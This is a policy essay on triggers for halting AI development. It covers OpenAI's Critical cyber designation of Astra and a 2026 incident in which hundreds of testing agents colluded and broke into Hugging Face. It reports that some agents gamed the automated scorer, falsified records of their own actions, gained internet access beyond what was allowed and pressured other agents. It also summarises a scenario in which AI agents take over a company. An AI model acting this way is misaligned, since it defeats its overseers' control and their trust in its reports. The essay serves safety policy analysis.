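The February designation also led the Midas Project, a watchdog group, to accuse OpenAI of breaking its own framework, Fortune reported that month. The group said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without certain safeguards required at the High level, which are meant to stop a model from acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI replied that the group had misinterpreted the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous".

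The wording of OpenAI's framework does allow two readings. The framework lists safeguards against a misaligned model, one that acts against its developer's intentions, among the requirements for large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber capability. But its description of the corresponding risk refers to models that can also act on their own for long periods. Both sides accepted that OpenAI had designated the model High and still disagreed about what OpenAI then had to do. A treaty would therefore need to define the required response as carefully as the condition that triggers it.

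### OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches Critical for cyberattacks if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended, critical real-world systems, and develop working attacks on them, without human intervention.
- Given only a broad goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking well-defended targets and carry it out from start to finish.

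Security researchers call previously unknown flaws zero-days, because the software's makers have had no time to fix them.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out that its Astra model had Critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of evaluations and expert assessments. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber concerns.

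OpenAI confirmed the designation 25 days later in *Path to Astra*. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, more recently published flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra managed to run code of its choosing far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two zero-days.

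Experts then had Astra target a browser and an operating system, both well defended. It built an attack that escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control.

This is more direct evidence than anyone has published on weapons uplift, where trials have to use harmless substitutes. A working attack on a real browser demonstrates the dangerous capability itself, at least on a small scale. Others can also check it, and OpenAI said it was reporting the two zero-days to the software's maintainers. If every hazard were this easy to demonstrate, the case for dangerous-capability triggers would be much stronger.

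Even so, the published evidence does not quite match the threshold. OpenAI did not specify which condition Astra had met, though its summary resembles the first. That condition refers to "many" critical systems and to flaws of all severity levels, whereas OpenAI described successes against a handful of targets. OpenAI also described the model as working "without a person guiding each step", which is a little weaker than the threshold's "without human intervention". OpenAI may well have had more evidence than it published. But a government that wanted to avoid a halt could have used any of these gaps to deny that Astra had met the threshold. There is no sign of such a dispute, perhaps because OpenAI made the designation itself and released the model two days later.

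### What the framework required and what OpenAI paused

OpenAI's framework commits the company to halt development at the Critical threshold, but only until it has specified adequate safeguards. This weakens the commitment, because the halt could end before those safeguards are built. But the framework separately requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk while the model is still in development.

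On 7 August OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules and let the rest continue. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a significant number of training and testing jobs were still on hold on 18 August. The company had also begun to monitor every use of Astra with tools. It estimated that its monitoring added roughly 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models.

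Whether OpenAI kept to its framework depends on when the obligation to halt began. If it began with the finding of 7 August, the wording seems to require a complete halt until OpenAI had specified its Critical safeguards. If it began with the designation of 1 September, OpenAI could reply that it had no reason to stop because its safeguards were ready by then. The second reading fits the text better because the framework ties the halt to the threshold itself. However, the framework also calls for "extreme caution" with models that OpenAI only forecasts will reach Critical. Under the second reading, a company can avoid ever halting by finishing its safeguards before its evaluation.

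OpenAI relied largely on its own tests to show that the safeguards were good enough. Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for Sol. The company's filters and account checks have to catch the rest, about one attempt in twelve. OpenAI also tested whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task they had been given. Sol tried in 56% of runs without the usual safeguards, and Astra never did. As an extra precaution, OpenAI initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* notes that OpenAI expected the restrictions to hinder some legitimate defensive work.

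The best-known pause also had another cause. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. *Path to Astra* and Fortune's August report both link this pause to the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which did not involve Astra. OpenAI's announcement of 18 August gives both the break-in and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. Neither OpenAI post gives the dates of the pause, so outsiders cannot tell whether it began before the finding of 7 August.

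| Pause or delay | What stopped | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks in summer 2026 | Reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models intended for release, including some Astra training | The break-in, along with the evidence about Astra |
| From 7 August | Astra work that did not meet the new security rules | Astra's possible Critical capability |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | The break-in, along with the evidence about Astra |
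| 11 days from late September | Training and testing of OpenAI's most capable models | An agent's escape from network restrictions |

OpenAI restarted its largest run four days before it designated Astra Critical. The designation therefore stopped very little, although OpenAI continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs.

The September pause was broader. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* ("OpenAI reveals a dangerous loss of control over its model"), a report on the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家). Of all the pauses, this one most resembled the halt in OpenAI's framework, but a security failure caused it, not a capability threshold.

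### How the companies revised their policies

Both companies revised their policies as their models became more dangerous. Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but it dropped that commitment in February 2026. In the new policy, quoted by Axios, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, this could lead to "a world that is less safe".

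Anthropic has a point that a careful company may give the lead to a less careful one if it stops alone. But nearly every company can name a competitor it considers less careful, so almost any of them could use the same argument to justify not pausing.

OpenAI's framework contains a more limited version of the argument. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

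A treaty that bound every developer would remove much of this problem. OpenAI made a similar point on 30 November, when it proposed shared safety standards for the industry. It cited the competitive cost of its September pause as a reason for them, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). InfoCom points out in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) ("OpenAI proposes limits and safeguards for superintelligence") that the proposal did not settle who would enforce the standards. Citing TechCrunch, InfoCom also reports that Anthropic delayed the start of training for new advanced models by six weeks, a decision Anthropic described as independent of any security incidents. A company may therefore slow down without a pledge, but nobody can make it keep to that decision.

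OpenAI has revised its policy once and begun a second revision. It called its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) a "living document". The second version, in April 2025, removed persuasion from the dangers the company tracks most closely. OpenAI argued that many of the risks needed society-wide solutions and that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz called this argument "entirely unpersuasive". He pointed out that the first version had set a Critical threshold for content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief. After the revision, a model could be that persuasive without crossing any threshold in the framework.

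In the same version, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical, but it appears not to have done so. When OpenAI announced the rewrite on 18 August 2026, it already suspected that Astra was Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* explains that most of the document dated from 2023 and that models were now approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds described in it. OpenAI wanted a "broader approach" combining monitoring, security and evidence of good behaviour throughout training. Two weeks later it designated Astra under the existing framework, and *Path to Astra* linked to the April 2025 update.

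The rewriting was still under way at the end of September. OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was working on a framework to put its new practices into writing. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already rely on safety cases. OpenAI wants to require this kind of documentation before any major reinforcement learning run continues, though it accepts that AI safety cases cannot yet be as rigorous as those in other industries.

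OpenAI was already using some of these practices by 18 November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before public release. OpenAI had also held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. But OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the Preparedness Framework by the end of November. The commitment to halt at Critical therefore seems to remain in place, alongside newer practices that may eventually replace it.

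### Changes in conduct without outside enforcement

Within a few days in September 2026, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical for cyberattacks, and Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived with it. The Critical classification came with restrictions on the model, and the suspicion that Astra was that capable had already led to weeks of delay and expensive monitoring. The AGI claims had no reported effect, and no developer appears ever to have paused because somebody declared AGI.

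This difference does not show that dangerous capabilities make better triggers, because OpenAI had decided in advance what it would do about a Critical model but had made no such plan for AGI. The term AGI did have consequences in the contract between Microsoft and OpenAI, which tied money and research rights to it. A general-intelligence trigger with a definite response might also change what companies do, but no company has tried one.

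In Astra's case, OpenAI set the threshold, ran most of the tests and gave the verdict. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July, weeks before the finding about Astra, OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which was responsible for this work and assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains in place.

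OpenAI has since given more outsiders access to some of its internal models, data and staff. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that four organisations, including METR, received this access in November. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. This could expose weak safeguards, but the four organisations will mostly study how models behave and how well OpenAI controls them. OpenAI would still decide whether a model had crossed a threshold.

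Governments had little say in any of these decisions. OpenAI voluntarily told the White House about Astra's delay, according to an official quoted by Axios. California does prohibit large developers from making misleading statements about whether they comply with their safety frameworks, which gives a voluntary policy some legal force. But a company can still weaken its policy openly.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky practices, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*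 (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI developer had found.

Bonta also alleges that OpenAI obstructed his investigations and withheld the full list of incidents it knew about (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). If so, even a state with subpoena powers struggled to find out what had happened inside a company within its borders, and inspectors from a rival country would have a harder time.

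His central claim is that OpenAI tested models "it knew to be dangerous" in an insecure environment. No court has ruled on this. If he is right, a more precise threshold would not have prevented the tests, because OpenAI already knew the models were dangerous. An outside body with the power to stop the tests might have done so.

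## The reply that hazard lists miss broadly capable systems

A dangerous-capability trigger applies only to the danger it names. People who favour a generality trigger think this weakness gets worse as AI systems become more general. A broadly capable system can write persuasively, program, plan long projects, handle money and direct the work of others. An evaluator would have little reason to worry about any one of these skills, but the system or its user might combine them to cause severe harm in a way that no dangerous-capability trigger names.

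The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of skills. Twenty skills make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Nearly all of these are harmless, but evaluators can't be sure which are dangerous without examining them, and they have only a few months before the next model arrives. A system that can only predict protein shapes has far fewer skills to combine, so a list can cover its dangers reasonably well. On this view, a halt should depend on generality because generality makes the dangers hard to list.

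### Three ways for a list to miss a danger

Andrea Miotti made an early version of this argument well before his 2026 proposal to ban superintelligence. *Taking control* (Miotti 2025), a paper he wrote with Akash Wasil for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, criticises company policies that rely on tests for dangerous capabilities. He argues that such policies need a complete list of dangerous scenarios, a complete list of dangerous capabilities and evaluations that accurately track them all. None of these exists. He thinks even looking for a complete list of scenarios is a mistake, because people regularly discover new abilities in AI systems that millions already use.

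A list of hazards can miss a danger in three ways:

- The hazard is not on the list, because nobody thought of it or because the list's writers left it out.
- The hazard is on the list, but a model causes harm while it is still below the threshold.
- The hazard is on the list and the model is above the threshold, but the test fails to reveal this.

A hazard list can miss a danger because negotiators left it off, because they set its threshold too high, or because the test for it failed. Only the first problem is specific to lists, since a generality trigger also needs a threshold and a test. A missed danger is therefore an argument for a generality trigger only if the list omitted it.

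Scher and colleagues explain why thresholds are hard to set. An automated training process produces a modern AI model's behaviour by adjusting hundreds of billions of numbers or more, and nobody can reliably work out from those numbers how the model will act in a new situation. Nobody knows how much training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities either, so Scher and colleagues propose a cap below the scale developers have already reached. They would ban any new training run that uses more than 10²⁴ computing operations, about a quarter of what they estimate the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and require approval and monitoring above 10²².

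*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), a short article in *Science*, discusses how tests could miss the danger in AI agents that can plan over long periods far more effectively than people. Suppose a developer trains such an agent to obtain as much reward as possible, where the reward is a score for doing what the developer wants. People can withhold the reward, so the agent could secure more of it by taking control away from them. A sufficiently good planner would have a reason to deceive people until it had an opportunity to take control, so it would behave well during a test, which would probably not reveal the danger.

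Evaluators could try to expose such an agent by giving it a chance to escape human control. But *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), from CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Cohen was a fellow, says that such a test might give the agent a real opportunity to escape.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that governments should not let developers build sufficiently capable long-term planners, and should strictly control the resources needed to build them. Their rule depends on one broad ability, long-term planning, rather than on a particular harm or on general intelligence as a whole. It would still need a definition of "sufficiently capable" that officials could apply before anyone had built the planner.

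### The Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the most serious real case for checking these arguments. OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. Each agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a program to retrieve hidden data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks may have been impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks caused most of the trouble.

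OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 later took part in the attack. The three investigators, from METR and the research organisation Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They took no payment from the company, though it could remove confidential information from their report.

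The agents had already found a general way to produce the right answers and were not mainly trying to steal them. But they expected an automated scorer to reject any answer they had not obtained in the intended way, so they looked for clues about how to fool it, and Hugging Face seemed likely to hold some. OpenAI later explained that its scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved the agents' results.

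| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent left a message for other agents on an internal OpenAI service |
| 26 May | An agent gained internet access that OpenAI had not intended it to have |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity caused an outage, and OpenAI's security team began to respond |
| 8 July | OpenAI had rebuilt the service and resumed testing; agents set up a new message board |
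| 11 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents |

At first sight, a model below the threshold had caused harm in this case. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its involvement on 21 July and named GPT-5.6 Sol as one of the models. The company had rated Sol High for cyberattacks, not Critical. OpenAI's framework generally requires safeguards before release for a High model, but during development as well for a Critical one. The High rating therefore left the company much freer to decide how to protect its own tests, apart from the disputed requirements for large-scale internal use.

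However, Sol played only a small part. OpenAI's August account attributes most of the attack to an unnamed research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and does not say how the company rated it. That model may have met the Critical condition on new attacks against well-defended targets. The agents found previously unknown flaws in real systems and combined them without human direction. But they also used login details that people had accidentally left public, so it is debatable how well defended the targets were. If the unnamed model was Critical, the rating process missed it, and the threshold may have been in the right place.

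The harm was also much smaller than the severe harm OpenAI's thresholds are meant to prevent. The agents obtained a limited amount of Hugging Face's private data, and OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected. A defender of the framework could therefore fairly say that a trigger meant for catastrophes should not have fired. But that does not settle whether a stronger model behaving the same way would cause a catastrophe before any trigger fired.

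Karnofsky, OpenAI and the World Economic Forum had all already listed hacking as a hazard. This attack was unusual because of how the agents worked together. One agent coordinated much of the effort, handing out hundreds of assignments, and others passed parts of their assignments on. Some agents looked for others with little time left and pressed them to run experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' chances of passing. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several goals that even a very long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone.

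This is good evidence that ordinary skills can make a listed hazard worse. Delegating, keeping notes and recruiting help are everyday office skills, and an evaluation of one agent working alone would not show what hundreds could do together. Still, Karnofsky had foreseen this danger in outline. In 2024 he considered tripwires for coordination and for evading oversight, but he did not develop them, and the lists in use did not include the danger.

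Ability was only part of the problem. OpenAI identifies four patterns behind the incident: cheating to obtain reward, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. These are tendencies rather than abilities. Some agents read the message board, described the activity as unethical and refused to join in, but a test of general ability would not have separated them from the rest.

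Astra further complicates the argument for a generality trigger, because it is more capable than Sol yet never attacked the surrounding systems in the simulated tests where Sol often did. OpenAI takes this as evidence that its training improved the model's behaviour. Cohen and colleagues' argument implies that good behaviour in tests would be much less reassuring from a sufficiently capable planner, which might be concealing its intentions. The result fits both explanations, and another test of the same kind would not show which is right.

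The July agents tried to deceive in a limited way. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained small falsified entries. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people, and they often wrote this openly in their reasoning. OpenAI had not switched on its monitoring of that reasoning for these tests. It later estimated that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. So evaluators could still have detected this behaviour in 2026, but an agent that falsified its records more thoroughly would be much harder to assess.

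In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that she had expected the investigation to show that a few agents had escaped separately and gone looking for answer keys. She was surprised by the number of agents, their cooperation and their real aims. Compared with the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier, the incident feels to her "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

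Cotra fears that AI agents could take power through an AI company's ordinary business. They would first keep unauthorised copies of themselves running inside the company, then weaken the systems for detecting them. They would recruit newer models and try to influence how the company trained them. As staff handed over more work, the agents could gain control of the company, and eventually of institutions that depended on it. Cotra expects leading agents to be capable of the first step by about the end of February 2027.

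Her scenario is closer to an unlisted route than the July attack was, because most of its steps are work that companies want agents to do. But it is a forecast, and the July agents made no serious attempt to follow it. It also overlaps with hazards already named, such as unauthorised self-copying, which the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* gives as an example. A list that included self-copying might catch the first step of her scenario if the test for it worked.

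### Persuasion after OpenAI stopped tracking it

Persuasion, which OpenAI dropped from its thresholds in April 2025, is a clearer example of an omission. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would instead use its terms of service to restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and would watch for violations after release.

Fourteen months later, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a preprint from researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. If OpenAI had kept its persuasion category, it would at least have had to consider whether results like these brought a model near a threshold.

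But OpenAI and Karnofsky had both foreseen this hazard. OpenAI had listed it, considered it and taken it off, while Karnofsky had included it among his six tripwires only four months earlier. The case shows that a list's owner can shorten it, which is an argument for giving somebody else control of the list. It is much weaker evidence that broadly capable systems have dangers nobody can predict.

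Raising more money than a canvasser also does not show that an AI system could turn a population against its government or persuade a company's staff to disable their safeguards. OpenAI could reasonably say that better evidence of persuasion is not evidence of severe harm. However, its replacement has a gap, because terms of service govern what customers do with a model and do not cover agents persuading other agents. This happened in July, when one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another posted the word "GO" and a six-minute deadline.

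### How Mythos Preview acquired its hacking skills

A third case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic says it did not explicitly train to find and exploit software flaws. The company says these skills followed from general improvements in programming, reasoning and the ability to work independently. Outsiders can't check this account, but it is plausible because finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to attack it.

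If the account is right, it supports an important part of the reply. Developers can produce a dangerous ability while trying only to produce useful ones, so a company's plans for a model are a poor guide to its hazards. But the list already included hacking, which people had worried about for years, and Anthropic found the skills when it tested for them. The case is a reason to run every hazard test on each more capable model, even if its developers have no interest in the hazard being tested. It would favour a generality trigger only if general ability and particular dangers rise together closely enough for general ability to predict the dangers.

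### Four answers from the other side

Defenders of dangerous-capability triggers can answer that hazard lists can be revised. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company expects to keep revising the framework as it learns more. After the July incident, OpenAI or the drafters of a treaty could add unauthorised cooperation between agents to the hazards they test for. A treaty could let a technical body add hazards quickly but require a much larger majority to remove one, which would make it difficult to drop a hazard quietly, the way persuasion was dropped.

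Extending a list after each incident works for dangers that people survive the first time. That covers most hazards, but not the ones for which people most want a halt. Scher and colleagues worry about systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure, in which case nobody would be left to amend the list. Cotra worries that future agents may hide their activity better and companies may play down what they find, so there may not be another warning as clear as July's.

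An incident could itself trigger a halt, for example if an AI system gained access its developer had not authorised or attacked an outside organisation. Nobody would need to predict the harm or agree about the system's intelligence, and a victim such as Hugging Face could report the attack independently. OpenAI has already adopted a small version of this. After one of its most severe internal alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The July incident also led to longer pauses in training, although no threshold had required them.

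Such a trigger would have to respond to small incidents, because a halt after a large one might come too late. There were many small incidents in this case. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, and failed to act on others. One team had noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. A rule that stopped testing after any unauthorised internet access could have taken effect more than six weeks before the break-in. But the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating, so OpenAI repaired the affected service and resumed the tests. An incident trigger works only if somebody notices the incident, recognises what it is and reports it, and a company that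 expects a halt has a reason to describe the incident as a software fault.

Others would emphasize access. OpenAI ran the July tests without the protections it uses for customers. When it repeated the test with ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and software, it found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. Based on later tests, it also believes that the safeguards then on its public products would have prevented the incident. If so, the same models could be dangerous in one setting and fairly safe in another, and a halt triggered by ability alone would stop both uses.

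These estimates come from OpenAI, and Wijk and colleagues did not set out to check them. The case also shows how hard it is to limit access. OpenAI had cut the agents off from the internet except through a service that let them install software, and the agents found a previously unknown flaw in that service. People discussing Cotra's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum asked why OpenAI had not disconnected the machines. Disconnecting them would have been much safer, but agents that can't reach any outside system are of little use for most of the work companies want from them. Limits that contain one model may not contain one that is better at hacking, so a rule about access would still need some measure of ability.

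No generality trigger gave warning in July 2026 either, because none was in force. Whether one would have fired depends on its terms. A trigger based on Chen and colleagues' standards for human-level AI would have fired by February. One set at human-level performance on ARC-AGI-3 would probably not have fired, since Sol's score on the Standard harness was far too low. A trigger set at superintelligence, as the main proposals recommend, would not have fired when 700 agents attacked a company.

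A compute threshold would have been more likely to prevent the attack. Miotti proposed the same limit as Scher and colleagues, 10²⁴ operations, which would almost certainly have prohibited training a model as large as Sol. It would also have prohibited other leading models, whether or not they showed any tendency to break out of a test, before anyone knew that July's attack was possible.

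## Whether general ability predicts specific dangers

If dangerous skills rise in step with general ability, states could halt development at a stated general score without agreeing on what AGI is, and gain some protection even against dangers that nobody had listed. But if each dangerous skill rises at its own pace, a general score is a poor guide to danger, and evaluators have to look for each hazard separately. Researchers can partly check which is the case by measuring how well general ability predicts results on particular tests.

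### How a general-ability index works

The best-known general-ability index is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines benchmark results into one score. It is published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. METR used a score of this kind in its study of Anthropic. The ECI's method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). Google DeepMind funded that work and employs two of the five authors.

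A plain average of scores would be unfair, because developers and researchers test different models on different benchmarks, and a model that faced mostly hard ones would look weak. Ho and colleagues therefore estimate the ability of the models and the difficulty of the benchmarks at the same time. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows a logistic curve:

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

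Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%, and with a steep slope, a small gain in capability produces a large gain in score.

For example, Ho and colleagues estimate a capability of 1.77 for GPT-4o and 2.65 for GPT-5. Suppose a hypothetical benchmark has a difficulty of 2.0 and a slope of 3. For GPT-4o, 3 × (1.77 − 2.0) is −0.69, which gives a score of about 33%. For GPT-5, 3 × (2.65 − 2.0) is 1.95, which gives about 88%. With a slope of 1, the scores would be closer, at 44% and 66%.

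Ho and colleagues worked backwards from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, using a computer to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced the scores. The formula uses only differences between capability and difficulty, so the zero point is arbitrary, and Ho and colleagues set it at the difficulty of one easy benchmark. For its public index, Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 points and GPT-5 gets 150, with no maximum. Epoch AI found that the best models had gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared.

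### How much one factor explains

Ho and colleagues accept that one number can't fully describe a model. The index is useful only if models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on others, and researchers had found signs of this before the index existed. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) proposed that the computation used in training is linked to a model's more complex skills through a few underlying abilities, which researchers can extract from ordinary benchmarks.

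In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) reduced many capability benchmarks to a single score per model and compared it with results on tests presented as measures of AI safety. About half of the safety tests closely tracked general capability. Measures of weapons risk had a significant negative correlation with it. Higher scores on these tests indicate safer models, so more capable models tended to have more hazardous knowledge.

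That supports a generality trigger only for dangerous knowledge. A model that gets better at answering questions about chemistry and biology will probably also get better at answering dangerous questions in those fields. Ren and colleagues found much weaker correlations for other properties, including how well a model resists attackers who adapt their methods. A general score would therefore be a poor guide to whether a malicious user could get past a model's safeguards.

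Epoch AI has since measured the common factor in several ways.

| What was compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Pairs of benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics | Median rank correlation of 0.79 |
| Pairs of benchmarks in different categories | Median rank correlation of 0.68 |
| All benchmark scores, reduced to one component | About half of the variance explained |
| Actual scores and the scores the index predicts, on benchmarks with more than 40 results | 81% of the variance explained, on average |
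| The index and the length of software task that a model can complete | 85% of the variance explained |

The "about half" figure comes from Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), in which Greg Burnham used principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second sum that captures as much as possible of the rest. In the first sum, the main benchmarks all had positive weights of similar size, as one would expect if it measured general ability. The second captured much less of the variation and was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at working as agents but weak at vision and mathematics, and a colleague noted that this described Anthropic's Claude. The remaining variation looked like noise.

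The 81% is higher partly because the formula allows for curved relationships, and partly because the index is computed from the same scores it predicts. The last row of the table is better evidence because Ho and colleagues fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest, using task lengths that METR had measured separately. Among the individual benchmarks with enough data, the median explained only 62%.

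All these figures probably overstate how well an index would work as a trigger, because they cover models from several years. Epoch AI warns that models released far apart will rank similarly on almost any benchmark, which inflates the correlations. Height, similarly, predicts vocabulary very well among children aged two to twelve but hardly at all among eight-year-olds. An inspector enforcing a halt would mostly have to compare models released within a few months of one another, and the correlations among those models could be much lower.

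Other researchers disagree about how many factors there are. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that of two 2023 analyses of language models, one found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and the other found one. It attributes the conflict partly to the choice of tests. Psychologists spent decades assembling tests that cover most of human intelligence before they trusted this kind of analysis, and nobody has done the same for AI.

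### Why the scores move together

The cause of the correlation matters more than its size for dangers that nobody has listed. Burnham describes two possible causes. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves it makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together only because customers want all of them and developers work on each.

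Benchmark scores might rise together because one general ability underlies them all, or because developers work on many skills at once. The scores would look much the same either way, but the index would help predict an unlisted danger only if the first explanation is right. Under the second, a skill improves when developers work on it, and nobody is deliberately working on a dangerous skill that nobody has thought of, so that skill might or might not improve as the index rises.

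Burnham sees the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's concentration on programming did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. He thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence. Anthropic says Mythos Preview became good at hacking without explicit training for it, which fits the deep world better. The truth may be a mixture, in which skills spread easily between related fields such as programming and hacking but less easily to distant ones.

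Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that "general intelligence" in psychology describes correlations between abilities, not simply how many abilities someone has. A company could therefore build a system that has very many skills but no common factor behind them. The system might meet most definitions of AGI, yet its score on familiar tests would help little in predicting the next skill.

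Burnham suggests testing this by giving models an unusual benchmark that they could not have seen in training and checking whether the results follow the index. This is hard because outsiders don't know what was in the training data. ARC-AGI-3 was unusual enough when it appeared, but every leading model scored close to zero, so the first results could not show whether models that did better on the index were also better at its games. Burnham also warns that people pay more attention to benchmarks on which top models do badly, which would make the common factor look weaker than it is.

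### The cyber trend and the general trend

Hacking is the dangerous skill with the most public data. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, measures models' hacking skill by "time horizon", the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Task length is the institute's estimate of how long a human expert would take. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes.

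In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, close to the 4.2 months it calculated from METR's data on software tasks in general, so hacking and programming seemed to be advancing together. Then it tested Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and both did substantially better than even the faster trend predicted. But adding Mythos Preview to METR's data barely changed the doubling time for software tasks, from 4.2 months to 4.

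The institute could not say how far above the trend the two models were. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. It also completed both of the institute's simulated attacks on company networks, including one that no model had completed before, though these networks had no active defences.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reached a similar result with a different method. It combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into a cyber version of the index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval, three to thirteen months) and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (one to five months).

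The general index, the ECI, showed no comparable jump, at least on one reading. In May 2026, Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* argued that people had overreacted to Mythos, which was "not actually far off trend" on the ECI. Marcus relied on a graph by the writer Ramez Naam, and there was no official score to check it against. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* also reported that outsiders had put the model on trend, but noted that Anthropic's internal version of the index made this less clear.

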